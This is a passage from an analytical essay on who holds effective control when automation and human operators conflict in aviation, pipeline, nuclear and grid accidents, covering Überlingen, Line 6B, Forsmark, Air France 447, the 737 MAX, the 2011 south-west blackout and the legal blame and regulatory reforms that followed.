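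The controller in Zurich did not know what instructions TCAS had issued to either crew. He was handling the whole airspace alone, using two workstations and two radio frequencies, while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled a visual warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and had also cut the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own system had raised an alarm at 21:33:24, tried eleven times to phone him. When the Boeing's crew reported their descent, he had already turned to another aircraft, whose call overlapped with theirs.

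The Tupolev's instructor, who was in command, had seconds to decide between the two orders. When the copilot told him that the TCAS instruction was to climb, he replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked "descend?" and repeated the TCAS instruction when it came again, but he had no official role on this flight and did not insist. The BFU found the instructor's decision understandable from his point of view. Because the controller had sounded urgent and mentioned the other aircraft, he seemed to have the situation under control.

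The Tupolev's manual did not make clear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. One paragraph prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction, while another described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions and TCAS as an aid when crews had no contact with a controller. The Tupolev's pilots had taken a TCAS course but had never practised with the system in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had practised with it in a simulator, but their exercises did not include a controller who contradicted TCAS.

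### Line 6B: restarting a broken pipeline

At 17:58 on 25 July 2010, Enbridge's Line 6B oil pipeline ruptured in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. The operator controlling it from Edmonton, Canada, was finishing a planned shutdown. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the nearest pumping station shut itself down and three alarms appeared almost at once. Within five minutes, a leak-detection system that compares the oil entering and leaving the pipeline raised its most serious alarm.

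An analyst blamed the alarm on column separation, a bubble of vapour that forms when oil does not completely fill a pipe. This can happen during a shutdown and set off the same alarm as a leak. The alarm soon cleared, as it always does when the flow stops, and the staff stopped worrying about it. The pipeline stayed off overnight as planned.

The two explanations should have been easy to tell apart after a restart. Pumping would fill a bubble in the pipe and the pressure would rise, whereas with a hole the pressure would stay low and oil would keep disappearing. The operator started the pumps at 04:04, and a shift leader estimated that the gap would take about 20 minutes to fill. After almost an hour, the pressure just past the Marshall station had never exceeded 3 psi. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons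 since the restart. The operator told a colleague at the terminal that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking", and he shut the line down at 05:03.

At that point the staff had strong evidence of a leak, but the analyst called the alarm false, arguing that the leak-detection software was unreliable during column separation. This reasoning was circular, because the alarm was part of the evidence for column separation. The staff did have some reason to doubt the software, which had not been set up correctly for valves closed for an inspection. The supervisor on call told them to try again, and they ran the pumps from 07:20 to 07:52 with the same result. "Something about this feels wrong," the operator said at the end of his shift.

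An operator on the next shift found the previous evening's sudden pressure drop in the records. His shift leader asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. The manager thought they shouldn't, partly because nobody had phoned to report a leak, and said he was comfortable with another restart. But residents had been calling the local emergency number about the smell since 21:25, and firefighters had not found the source. At 11:17 a gas utility worker phoned Enbridge to report oil in a creek. Enbridge's staff closed valves on both sides of the rupture within about a minute.

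The two restarts pumped out about 683,000 gallons, or 81 per cent of the oil spilled. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time of the NTSB's report.

Enbridge required operators to shut down a line if they could not clear a column separation within ten minutes, a rule that should have limited the damage. The company introduced the rule after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when staff in the same control room blamed column separation and kept pumping for more than an hour, according to an NTSB passage quoted by The Tyee (2012). In 2010, one operator pointed the shift leader to a draft procedure that allowed longer pumping if staff first estimated how long the pipe would take to fill. Canada's National Energy Board, which regulated Enbridge's control room, found that the company had not followed its approved procedures.

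By the working test, the Edmonton staff had effective control, and they used it to restart the pipeline twice. They had the information, many hours to act, a stop command that worked and no doubt about who was running the pumps.

### When people made up for failed automation

Investigators seldom see cases in which an operator saved the situation after automation failed, but *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013) describes two from nuclear plants. The paper grew out of a survey for the Swedish nuclear regulator, *Utredning och kartläggning av tillfällen då människan räddat och förbättrat en situation* (Lackman, 2011), which describes three events from Spain, Switzerland and Sweden. Lackman found them by searching the regulator's publications and asking specialists for illustrative examples, so the survey does not show how often such rescues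 happen.

At the Vandellós plant in Spain in October 1989, a turbine broke apart. Leaking hydrogen exploded, and the fire melted the pipes that supplied compressed air to most of the valves. Seawater also flooded the reactor building. The reactor had stopped automatically, but its cooling was in danger. Each air-driven valve had a hand wheel, so staff could adjust the valves manually while the control room kept the last two cooling fans running. At the worst point, the reactor was within 5°C of the temperature at which it could have lost all cooling. Staff restored the heat removal system the next day.

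At 13:20 on 25 July 2006, a mistake during work on the high-voltage grid caused a short circuit outside the Forsmark 1 reactor in Sweden. The plant disconnected from the grid, and its internal voltage briefly jumped. The reactor's safety equipment had four separate power supplies, A to D, each with batteries to keep vital instruments running without a break and a diesel generator to power the pumps.

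The jump in voltage knocked out the battery systems in A and B. All four diesel generators started, but each needed power from its battery system before it could connect to the pumps and other equipment. Generators A and B therefore ran without supplying anything. According to KSU, supplies C and D probably survived because of small differences in their circuits.

| Time after the short circuit | What happened |
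|---|---|
| 35 seconds | The loss of two instrument supplies triggers a full automatic shutdown |
| 40 seconds | The shift manager calls for more staff |
| 45 seconds | First checks find reactor power as expected, but half of the control rods show no position |
| 8 minutes | Neutron readings confirm that the reactor has shut down |
| 14 minutes | The crew confirm that two of the four backup water pumps are running |
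| 20 minutes | The crew complete their first review and hold a short meeting |
| 22 minutes | The crew connect generators A and B by hand |
| 23 minutes | The displays show all control rods inserted |
| 45 minutes | A second review finds the reactor stable |

Control rods stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. Half of the indicators had failed, so the crew could not tell from the rods alone whether the shutdown had worked. They checked the neutron detectors, which measure the reaction itself, and made sure enough water was reaching the reactor before they changed anything.

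How much the crew's intervention mattered is debatable. Lackman and Söderlund call it crucial to the outcome. KSU found that the automatic systems had shut down the reactor and kept it adequately cooled throughout. The water level never fell below 1.9 metres above the core, and the two working supplies were enough. KSU's owners have an interest in presenting the plant as safe, but its account lists the pumps that were running and the water levels, which are consistent with its conclusion. The crew restored their displays and the missing safety margin, but a meltdown had not been imminent.

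Human intervention would have mattered more if the fault had spread. Operators would have had 40 to 60 minutes to restore power if all four generators had been out of action and the regional grid had supplied no power, according to a joint assessment by the plant's owner and the regulator. A meltdown would have been very likely after eight hours without any correction.

### What separated the rescues from the mistakes

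| Case | Time available | Information | Rule for the situation | Could people reverse the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Minutes to hours | Pressurizer level misleading, pressure correct | Training stressed the wrong danger | Yes, until the fuel overheated |
| Überlingen | 36 seconds | The Tupolev's crew did not know what TCAS had told the Boeing's | Manuals contradicted each other | Only in the first few seconds |
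| Line 6B | 17 hours | Correct alarms, low pressure, missing oil | Clear limit, not followed | They could stop the pumps but not recover the oil |
| Forsmark | At least tens of minutes | Many displays lost, neutron readings available | Practised emergency procedures | Yes |

More time alone did not lead to better decisions, since the Edmonton staff had the most and used it to repeat a failed test. The Forsmark crew's procedure made them restart their review once power returned, and they looked for a second kind of evidence when the first was missing. At Three Mile Island and in Edmonton, staff settled on an explanation early and judged later readings by it. It took someone new to the problem to close the valve at Three Mile Island and to find the pressure drop on Line 6B.

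Display quality does not explain the difference either. The Forsmark crew had lost many of their displays, while the staff in Edmonton had accurate alarms. But the Forsmark crew knew which readings were missing, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island trusted a light and a water level reading that did not mean what they thought.

The rescues and the mistakes also involved different kinds of intervention. The crews at Forsmark and Vandellós connected generators and moved valves by hand when the automation should have done so. The operators at Three Mile Island and the Tupolev's crew acted against a protective system that was working, and the staff in Edmonton dismissed one. An exception is the Lion Air crew who switched off the trim motor the night before the crash, who were right to act against a protective system.

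### Who should have the last word in an emergency?

Automatic protection can act on a measurement before anyone has explained it. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island started because the pressure was low, and they would have kept the core covered whatever the operators believed. Automatic protection can also give operators more time. Sweden's nuclear plants follow a 30-minute rule, under which automatic systems must carry out every action needed in the first half hour. Operators may act sooner but do not have to, and at Forsmark this gave the crew time to check before they connected the generators.

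The case for obeying the machine is even stronger in collision avoidance. An instruction to climb is safe only if the other aircraft does not climb too, and TCAS can coordinate this in half a minute, but two crews and a controller cannot. Relying on sight is a poor alternative. The Tupolev's crew had seen the Boeing, but the aircraft were closing at about 710 knots, and the BFU concluded that neither crew could have judged the danger by eye until the last few seconds. The BFU held that crews must follow a TCAS instruction because they have no better basis for a decision, and international rules later gave TCAS instructions priority over a controller's orders. But Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, makes an exception for dangers such as hitting the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

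Automatic protection fails when its measurements are wrong, as on Qantas 72, or when it loses power. It can also fail when events go beyond what its designers expected. Forsmark's designers had not allowed for such a large jump in voltage, and their four power supplies were similar enough for one fault to disable two of them. In these situations, a person with a hand wheel or a manual switch can take actions that the automation was not programmed to take.

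That is the best argument for human override, but override depends on the person understanding the situation. Lackman and Söderlund cite the psychologist James Reason, who studied many such rescues and argued that quick intuitive decisions are usually right when there is no time for analysis. The operators at Three Mile Island also decided quickly, based on their training, and were wrong. Override also fails when the action takes too long, as manual switching did in Spain.

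Removing the override entirely creates another problem, because people who take no part in decisions may understand the situation less well. Onnasch and colleagues found this in the experiments they reviewed. Lackman and Söderlund cite a similar result from 20 engineering students in a simulated nuclear control room. They also describe a Swedish plant where designers automated nearly all safety functions and left more routine work to people, partly to keep them alert.

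After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the nuclear industry tended to limit operators' ability to stop safety systems. At the Swedish plant, for example, operators can intervene in the automatic isolation of the reactor only when certain sensor readings allow it. A similar restriction at Three Mile Island could have kept the emergency pumps running while the pressure was low. But a restriction that relies on a sensor can also stop an operator from intervening when they have recognised that the sensor is wrong.

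These cases support making it easy for people to start a protective action and hard to stop one. Under this rule, operators could always add cooling or shut down a pipeline, but they would need independent evidence, such as a second type of measurement, before turning cooling off or restarting the pumps. The rule would have suited Three Mile Island and Line 6B, where the cautious action was clear and its downsides were small compared with the accident. It would not have helped at Überlingen, because neither climbing nor descending was safe in itself. It would also have been dangerous on the 737 MAX, where the supposed protection was pushing the nose down and the crew had only minutes to find the evidence against it.

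## Who was held responsible?

Operators who override a sound safety system, or fail to override a faulty one, are easy to blame because theirs is often the last human action before the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warned that blaming them can put responsibility in the wrong place. Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. That person protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. This can happen by accident or by intention, according to a summary by EPIC, a professional network for ethnographers.

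Elish developed the argument from several well-known accidents, including Air France 447, and from media coverage of them. It describes one way blame can be assigned but does not measure how often this happens. It is hard to test against official decisions because they serve different purposes. Investigators look for causes so that others can prevent a repeat, and need not find anyone liable. A civil settlement ends a claim, often without any admission. A criminal conviction establishes a particular offence, which may be narrower than causing the accident. A regulator that opens a case is only making an allegation.

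| Case | Who had to answer | Outcome | Criminal guilt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio blackout, 2003 | FirstEnergy | Settlement with shareholders | No |
| Taum Sauk, 2005 | AmerenUE | $15 million settlement with the federal regulator | No |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Air France and Airbus | Manslaughter convictions in May 2026 | Yes, but both have appealed |
| Merrimack Valley, 2018 | Columbia Gas | Guilty plea and a $53 million fine | Yes |
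| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Boeing | Fraud charge, dismissed after a series of agreements | No |
| Spanish blackout, 2025 | Red Eléctrica and generating companies | Proceedings still open | No, allegations only |

### Settlements and a guilty plea

AmerenUE settled with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) over the Taum Sauk breach for $15 million without having to admit fault, according to Hydropower Reform Coalition's *Taum Sauk P-2277*. The coalition, an advocacy group, also writes that the independent consultants' report and later FERC documents found the company negligent.

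In 2020 Columbia Gas pleaded guilty in federal court to violating the Natural Gas Pipeline Safety Act and was fined $53 million. Its parent, NiSource, avoided prosecution through a separate agreement that required it to sell Columbia Gas. Prosecutors focused on the company's safety procedures. They did not charge the crew who had closed the valves as instructed, or the controller in Columbus who had seen the pressure rise.

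FirstEnergy faced no comparable penalty for the 2003 blackout. The Task Force found that the company had broken several of NERC's operating rules, but those rules were voluntary at the time, so NERC could not fine it. In 2004 FirstEnergy agreed to pay about $90 million to settle shareholder lawsuits. The lawsuits also concerned restated accounts and a long shutdown at its Davis-Besse nuclear plant, so the payment was not for the blackout alone.

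### Boeing and the charge of misleading a regulator

In January 2021, US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS while the agency was deciding what training pilots needed. Prosecutors never charged the company with killing anyone. Boeing accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors put a charge on hold and later drop it if the company meets certain conditions. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines.

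In May 2024 the Department of Justice said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the two sides agreed on a new settlement of about $1.1 billion without a guilty plea, despite opposition from many of the victims' families. The judge dismissed the charge in November. Boeing was therefore not convicted, although it had admitted the facts behind the charge in 2021.

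Prosecutors also charged one of the two technical pilots, Mark Forkner. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. Forkner was not operating an aircraft when MCAS failed, so he does not fit Elish's definition exactly. But his case shows that an individual employee of the manufacturer can also be blamed.

### Did the pilots' errors break the chain?

The Air France 447 case bears most directly on Elish's argument because two courts disagreed about how the pilots' mistakes affected everyone else's responsibility for the crash. To convict the companies of manslaughter, prosecutors had to prove negligence and show how it had caused the crash (Khaleej Times, *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash*, 2026).

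In 2023 the trial court found carelessness and negligence, but no certain causal link to the crash. It acquitted both companies but held them liable under civil law. On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court reversed the acquittals. According to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026), the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain that included the pilots' actions.

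The appeal court traced that chain to faults that had built up over years. It found that Airbus had underestimated how serious speed sensor failures were and had not properly informed the airlines that used the sensors. It also found that Air France had not trained its pilots suitably for the danger and had paid too little attention to repeated icing incidents. Airbus had pointed to the crew's erratic actions. The court did not rule out piloting errors, but it considered the crew poorly equipped for an extremely complex failure, and Madec said nothing could be held against them.

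The disagreement was about how to treat a human error that comes between a company's negligence and an accident. One approach treats the error as a new cause, so the company's earlier failings can stop counting in the case, even if they made the error more likely. The operator then becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame in law as well as in public opinion. The other approach holds the company responsible for the error if it was a predictable result of poor training or missing warnings. The second approach is more convincing for flight 447, because Air France and Airbus had years of incidents to learn from and the copilots had seconds to react.

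But the appeal court went further than this reasoning required, calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible" (The Standard, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*). Even if the pilots deserve no blame, the BEA's findings about the crew's mistakes can still help prevent another accident.

Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, which Khaleej Times put at a few minutes of revenue. The case concerned the companies, not their managers. Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son in the crash, told reporters he wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). A French pilots' union welcomed the verdict and said holding the pilots alone responsible would be unacceptable.

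The convictions are not final. Boursorama's *France-Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris* reports that both companies have appealed to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases. The appeals will concern points of law more than what happened in the cockpit.

### Spain's open cases

On 17 April 2026, Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, opened 20 sanctions proceedings over the blackout. According to Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026), one was against Red Eléctrica for an alleged "very serious" infringement, and the other 19 were against power plants for alleged "serious" ones. The plants, some of them nuclear or renewable, belonged to five companies, including Iberdrola, Endesa and Naturgy.

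The case against Red Eléctrica centres on which power plants it scheduled for that day, decisions that people made hours ahead, rather than on the control room's failure to switch reactors in the last seconds. A very serious infringement can carry a fine of up to €60 million, according to Telecinco's *Red Eléctrica se enfrenta a una sanción* (2026).

In a press release of 24 April announcing further cases, the regulator cautioned that the alleged breaches did not by themselves make the companies the cause of the blackout, which had several causes (CNMC, 2026). Some of the alleged breaches happened on other days. A company could therefore be fined for something that played no part in the collapse, or avoid a fine even though its equipment contributed.

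In October, Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that the CNMC expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and would leave Red Eléctrica's until last. By early December the regulator had calculated the first fines, all for minor infringements, and was preparing to notify the companies, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). It might downgrade some of the serious cases to minor ones. Only three cases remained in the most serious category, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia. The law allows up to 18 months for the most serious cases, so the one opened against Red Eléctrica in April 2026 could run until October 2027.

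### How well does Elish's argument hold up?

None of these penalties fell on a control-room operator or a pilot. Elish claimed only that operators can end up with the legal blame, so these cases don't refute the argument, and six cases are weak evidence of how often it happens. The pilots of flight 447 and of the two 737 MAX aircraft died, so no court could have tried them. Companies can also pay far more than employees can, which makes them the natural target of a civil claim.

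Blame also harms people before any court rules. The families of the flight 447 pilots waited almost 17 years for a judge to say that the crew had done all they could, and for much of that time Air France and Airbus defended themselves by blaming the crew. Court records don't show who lost a job or a reputation in the meantime.

Operators in these cases took some of the blame but much less of the formal punishment, so investigators' reports support Elish's argument more than the penalties do. Most reports list the operators' actions among the causes, and news coverage can easily shorten a long list of causes to "human error". But the reports rarely blame only the operators, and those on Asiana 214 and Turkish Airlines 1951 found fault with more than the crews.

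### An experiment with a drone and a shrinking list of options

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) used a simulated delivery drone to test whether supervisors themselves feel responsible for an outcome they could hardly influence. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos. In every video, a sound signalled that the drone was in trouble, and ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

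The researchers assigned each person to one of four groups. One group could choose from all six actions. For the others, a simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The correct action was always among those left, except in the tenth video, where every action led to a crash so that everyone would experience at least one. Afterwards, participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" and two similar statements about the system and its developer.

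People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. How responsible people felt did not differ significantly between those with two, four and six actions.

The effect on participants' ratings of their own responsibility was large. The researchers used a test that ranks all the answers and calculates a statistic, H, which grows as the groups' ranks move apart. Dividing H by the number of participants minus one gives a rough effect size between 0 and 1. This is about 0.36 (98.87 ÷ 273) for the participants' own responsibility and about 0.04 (11.35 ÷ 273) for the AI system's. The paper's abstract reports no change in how people judged the AI or its developer, but its detailed results include a small difference for the AI between the groups with one and six actions. Ratings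 of the developer did not differ significantly.

Restricting the choice improved the accuracy of decisions only when a single action was left. In this experiment, the design that prevented the most crashes also left people feeling least responsible. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, options that make someone feel involved but cannot change the outcome. Participants had one such option, a button that rejected every action, and used it in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

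Earlier crashes might explain the result. People with more options made more mistakes in the first nine videos, so some may have had those crashes in mind when they answered. The study also measured responsibility with a single question, and the participants had little or no drone experience and knew that nobody could get hurt.

The experiment shows that an interface can change how responsible a supervisor feels, but even a perfect version could not settle who deserves legal blame. A court decides whether the defendant had a duty, breached it and caused the harm, and a supervisor who feels blameless may still have ignored an alarm. The experiment also leaves out the people who do the blaming in Elish's argument, such as journalists, employers and juries. The change in feeling matters if people who feel less responsible also pay less attention, which the researchers did not test.

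### Should a duty to supervise depend on the power to intervene?

One view is that a duty to supervise a process should not count if the person given it cannot stop the process, because nobody can fail at an impossible task. Faas and colleagues note that moral responsibility usually requires both a causal contribution and enough understanding of the situation. The Osage operator at Taum Sauk contributed causally but lacked that understanding because the sensors were misleading. If the law recognises a duty that the person has no power to carry out, a company can satisfy it by putting someone in front of a screen, and that person can then be blamed. If the duty depended on real power to intervene, the company would first have to provide the information and controls.

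The opposing view is that under such a rule, a company could reduce its staff's legal exposure by giving them fewer controls, and a supervisor could excuse inattention by saying that intervention would have failed. A supervisor's power is also hard to judge in advance. FirstEnergy's operators might have prevented the blackout if they had questioned their silent alarms an hour earlier, so part of their power depended on how well they supervised. People who cannot control a process directly can also still notice a problem, warn others and refuse to restart the process.

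Both objections are much weaker if the law separates the company's duty from the employee's. A company should still have a duty to provide effective control even when it has failed to do so. An employee's duty should cover only what they could reasonably have known and done, including raising the alarm. In the Merrimack Valley, NiSource would then have had to justify a control room that could not shut off the gas, even though no regulation required remote valves. The controller would have been responsible only for noticing the alarms and calling for help, and did both promptly.

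## Which changes followed, and did they work?

To give supervisors effective control, a company has to change something concrete, such as a display, a valve, a program or a relay setting. Regulators and manufacturers made many such changes after the accidents. Neither the adoption of a new rule or design nor companies' compliance with it proves that failures became fewer or less harmful. That effect is hard to measure because large accidents are too rare for a reliable comparison of their numbers before and after a reform.

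### An alarm for failed alarms

In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators got no warning that their alarms had stopped working, and NERC's rules were voluntary. Congress passed a law in 2005 that made such rules enforceable, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007.

The Task Force recommended better real-time tools for operators, but a specific requirement to monitor those tools came much later. Since April 2018, a NERC standard, TOP-010, has required companies that run transmission grids to have a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm processor fails. A companion standard, IRO-018, applies the same requirement to reliability coordinators. Another standard, in force since 2017, requires a check at least every 30 minutes of whether the grid could withstand its next failure.

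A monitor that only checks whether the alarm program is running would have missed FirstEnergy's fault. A better one would send a test event through the system every minute and raise a separate signal if no alarm came out. The 30-minute check is also slow for a day like FirstEnergy's, when three major lines failed within 36 minutes.

Auditors can easily check whether a company has an alarm monitor, but not whether it has prevented a blackout. The earlier reforms were tested on 8 September 2011, after the standards became mandatory but before the alarm-monitor rule existed.

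### Eleven minutes in the south-west

That afternoon a technician at Arizona Public Service (APS) lost his place in a switching procedure at a substation near Yuma. A switch began to arc, and relays correctly disconnected a 500-kilovolt line that was carrying 1,391 MW westward from Arizona. The grid should have kept running after the loss of any single line, as it had when this one was lost two months earlier. This time about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico lost power, some in San Diego for 12 hours. A joint report by FERC and NERC (2012) reconstructed the sequence, in which the automation was conventional.

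Most of the lost line's power moved to five lines that ran south to San Diego past the San Onofre nuclear plant. An automatic scheme there would disconnect all five if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps. The rest of the power flowed through the smaller lines of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a utility in south-eastern California, and of its neighbours.

| Time | Event | Current on the five lines (amps) |
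|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The 500-kilovolt line trips | 5,900 |
| 15:28:16 | IID's two Coachella Valley transformers trip | 6,600 |
| 15:32:10 | IID's Ramon transformer trips, and 444 MW of demand begins to disconnect | Up to 7,800, then 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 | Two transformers near Yuma trip | 7,400 |
| 15:36:40 to 15:37:41 | More transformers and a power plant trip | 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | A line in southern IID trips | 8,400 |
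| 15:37:58 | An automatic scheme disconnects 432 MW of generation in Mexico | 9,500 |
| 15:38:02 | The same scheme disconnects a line from San Diego's grid to IID | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme opens all five lines | None |
| 15:38:38 | The last of the isolated area collapses | None |

No operator was watching the 8,000-amp limit on the five lines. California's grid operator was watching a different limit on them and believed it had 30 minutes to reduce the flow, so it ordered generators that needed 10 or 20 minutes to start.

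APS also wrongly told the reliability coordinator for the western grid that the line would be back within minutes, so the coordinator waited and issued no instructions. The voltages at the two ends of the line had drifted more than 60 degrees out of phase, so a relay would have blocked reconnection. APS had no tool that showed this difference while the line was out.

San Diego's utility estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 MW of customers in roughly two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. The separation scheme's limit of 8,000 amps corresponded to 3,100 MW, so disconnecting 240 MW would have cut the current by roughly 620 amps. The final current would then have been about 8,100 amps instead of 8,700, still just over the limit. FERC and NERC wrote only that earlier action might have averted the separation.

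### Tools that did not reach the operators

The companies had more monitoring software than the list of failures suggests. Forty-four minutes before the line tripped, IID's contingency analysis predicted that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would overload the other to 139 per cent of its normal rating, which was enough to trip it. The warning appeared without a sound or pop-up, as a coloured entry on a page that operators had to open themselves, and the operator did not open that page.

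An alarm might not have been enough, because IID habitually waited for a transformer to fail before starting extra generators. That would have worked on most days that summer, but on 8 September its fastest turbines needed about ten minutes, and the Ramon transformer tripped less than four minutes after the two at Coachella Valley.

APS had a state estimator and contingency analysis, but neither was operational. Its operators relied on a manual of failures that engineers had studied in advance, which did not cover the loss of this line together with that day's generator outages. A third utility, the Lower Colorado region of the Western Area Power Administration, lost its contingency analysis at 13:59 when its state estimator stopped finding solutions, and it told nobody. The regional coordinator's software showed several potential violations on that utility's grid, but the coordinator did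 not know that the utility could no longer detect them.

The coordinator had four operators on duty, in two offices, for the entire western grid. So many alarms sounded after the line tripped that the operator monitoring the grid had trouble ranking them, and the colleague who should have been running studies answered telephones instead. FERC and NERC suggested reviewing staffing, training and tools together. The coordinator's model also set the impedance of the Coachella Valley transformers at half the planning model's value, which made their calculated loading wrong by about 16 per cent.

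Three seconds after the line tripped, the load on the Coachella Valley transformers exceeded the maximum their metering equipment could report, so neither IID nor the coordinator had accurate readings from then on.

FERC and NERC compared the 2011 blackout with the one in 2003 and found the same three problems in both: inadequate planning studies, poor awareness in control rooms, and relays that left operators too little time. The reforms had therefore not removed the weaknesses they targeted. But one blackout doesn't prove that the reforms did no good, because nobody counts the disturbances that better tools stopped early.

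The inquiry did not determine whether any company had broken the mandatory standards. IID settled a separate enforcement case in 2014 by agreeing to a $12 million penalty. It also began adding an audible alarm and told operators to keep the contingency results on screen, while APS sped up work on its own system. *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response*, a page from WECC, which oversees reliability in the west, notes that the inquiry made 27 recommendations and that NERC's president followed with a letter about eight wider concerns.

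### Relay rules with a gap in their coverage

After the Ohio blackout, NERC also wrote a standard to stop relays from disconnecting equipment merely because it was carrying a heavy load. For transformers, it set the minimum trip point at 150 per cent of the nameplate rating or 115 per cent of the highest emergency rating, whichever was greater. The margin was meant to give operators time to respond.

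The Coachella Valley transformers had a normal rating of 150 MVA and an emergency rating of 165 MVA. If the normal rating is the nameplate figure, the standard would have put the trip point at 225 MVA. IID had set it at about 191 MVA. When the 500-kilovolt line tripped, the load on each transformer rose to about 195 MVA, so the relays disconnected both transformers within 40 seconds. Under the standard, the transformers would have stayed in service, overloaded, while operators looked for a remedy.

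The standard did not apply because one side of each transformer operated at 92 kilovolts, and NERC's rules generally covered equipment above 100. Yet about 12 per cent of the lost line's power had moved through IID's 92-kilovolt network. IID had mistakenly set the Ramon transformer's relay to 207 per cent of its rating instead of the intended 120, which gave operators nearly four extra minutes.

Data centres later exposed a similar gap, because NERC's standards were written for companies that run the grid and data centres are customers. NERC now proposes to create a category called "Computational Load Entity" and develop mandatory standards for it, according to the American Public Power Association, but neither is in place yet.

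Other automatic schemes made the 2011 blackout worse. One disconnected generators in Mexico to protect a transformer from overload, but the transformer was carrying only 38 per cent of its normal rating. In the inquiry's simulation, if the scheme had disconnected the line to IID but left the generators running, the current on the five lines would have settled at about 7,730 amps. San Diego would probably have kept its power.

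The San Onofre scheme was a "safety net" against a rare and severe disturbance, and it had never operated before. Nobody had studied how it would affect the surrounding grid. When it operated, it cut San Diego off from its last outside supply, and both reactors at San Onofre shut down even though they were still connected to the grid to the north. The inquiry found that the scheme could black out San Diego by itself if it operated by mistake when demand was high. It recommended that the owners consider switching the scheme off until they had checked this risk.

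Data on relay errors give only a partial picture of progress since then. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 1,085 incorrect relay operations in 2024, or 5.6 per cent of all operations, down from 6.4 per cent in 2020. But the scheme that disconnected the Mexican generators and the relay on Sammis-Star both worked exactly as they were set to. Incorrect operations can therefore become less common while devices that work correctly still have harmful settings.

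### How often do control-room tools fail?

The same NERC report lists 42 significant failures in 2024 of energy management systems, the software grid operators use to monitor and control their networks. That was up from 33 in 2023, although the five-year trend was downward. In 27 of the 42, operators completely lost the ability to monitor or control the grid. None of the failures caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load.

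From 2020 to 2024 the average failure lasted 77 minutes and the systems were available 99.992 per cent of the time, which is equivalent to about 42 minutes of failure per system per year. Software problems were the most common cause, but some failures in 2024 had simple causes. Operators at one control centre lost contact with equipment at another because a licence for the connection had expired, and one company lost all monitoring after it misconfigured the replacement for a failed clock.

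These figures can't show whether the reforms after 2003 worked, because they include no comparable count from before the reforms. They also measure only whether the tools were running. FirstEnergy's alarm failure and the Western Area Power Administration's loss of contingency analysis would probably be counted, since both lasted well over NERC's 30-minute reporting threshold. IID's unread warning would not be, because the software was working, and neither would APS's missing analysis, because the tool had never entered service.

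One reform appears to have caused some new failures. After 2011, FERC and NERC wanted companies to include more of their neighbours' equipment in their models. Many have done so, and the larger models depend on more outside data, which can be wrong, late or out of date. Losses of the state estimator or contingency analysis rose from 6 in 2023 to 10 in 2024, and NERC names external modelling as the main contributor. The numbers are small enough that the increase could be chance, but bad outside data also disabled MISO's estimator in 2003, when its model had the wrong status for a line on another company's grid.

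Backup systems also need supervision. When a main server fails, control software normally moves to a second server, a process called failover. At FirstEnergy, failover moved a stalled program onto the backup server, which then failed too. In June 2026, NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced new guidance for the industry on a "SCADA Failover Event".

### What pipeline controllers gained

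US regulators adopted rules for pipeline control rooms in December 2009. Companies must define controllers' responsibilities and authority, give them adequate displays, limit their fatigue, train them for emergencies and review alarms. The main deadlines fell in 2011 and 2012, so the Line 6B rupture happened after regulators had adopted the rules but before companies had to follow them fully.

The rules were in force by the time of the Merrimack Valley fires in 2018, and the controller responded promptly, as the rules are meant to ensure. But the rules deal mainly with controllers' knowledge and preparation, and they did not require a valve that the controller could close.

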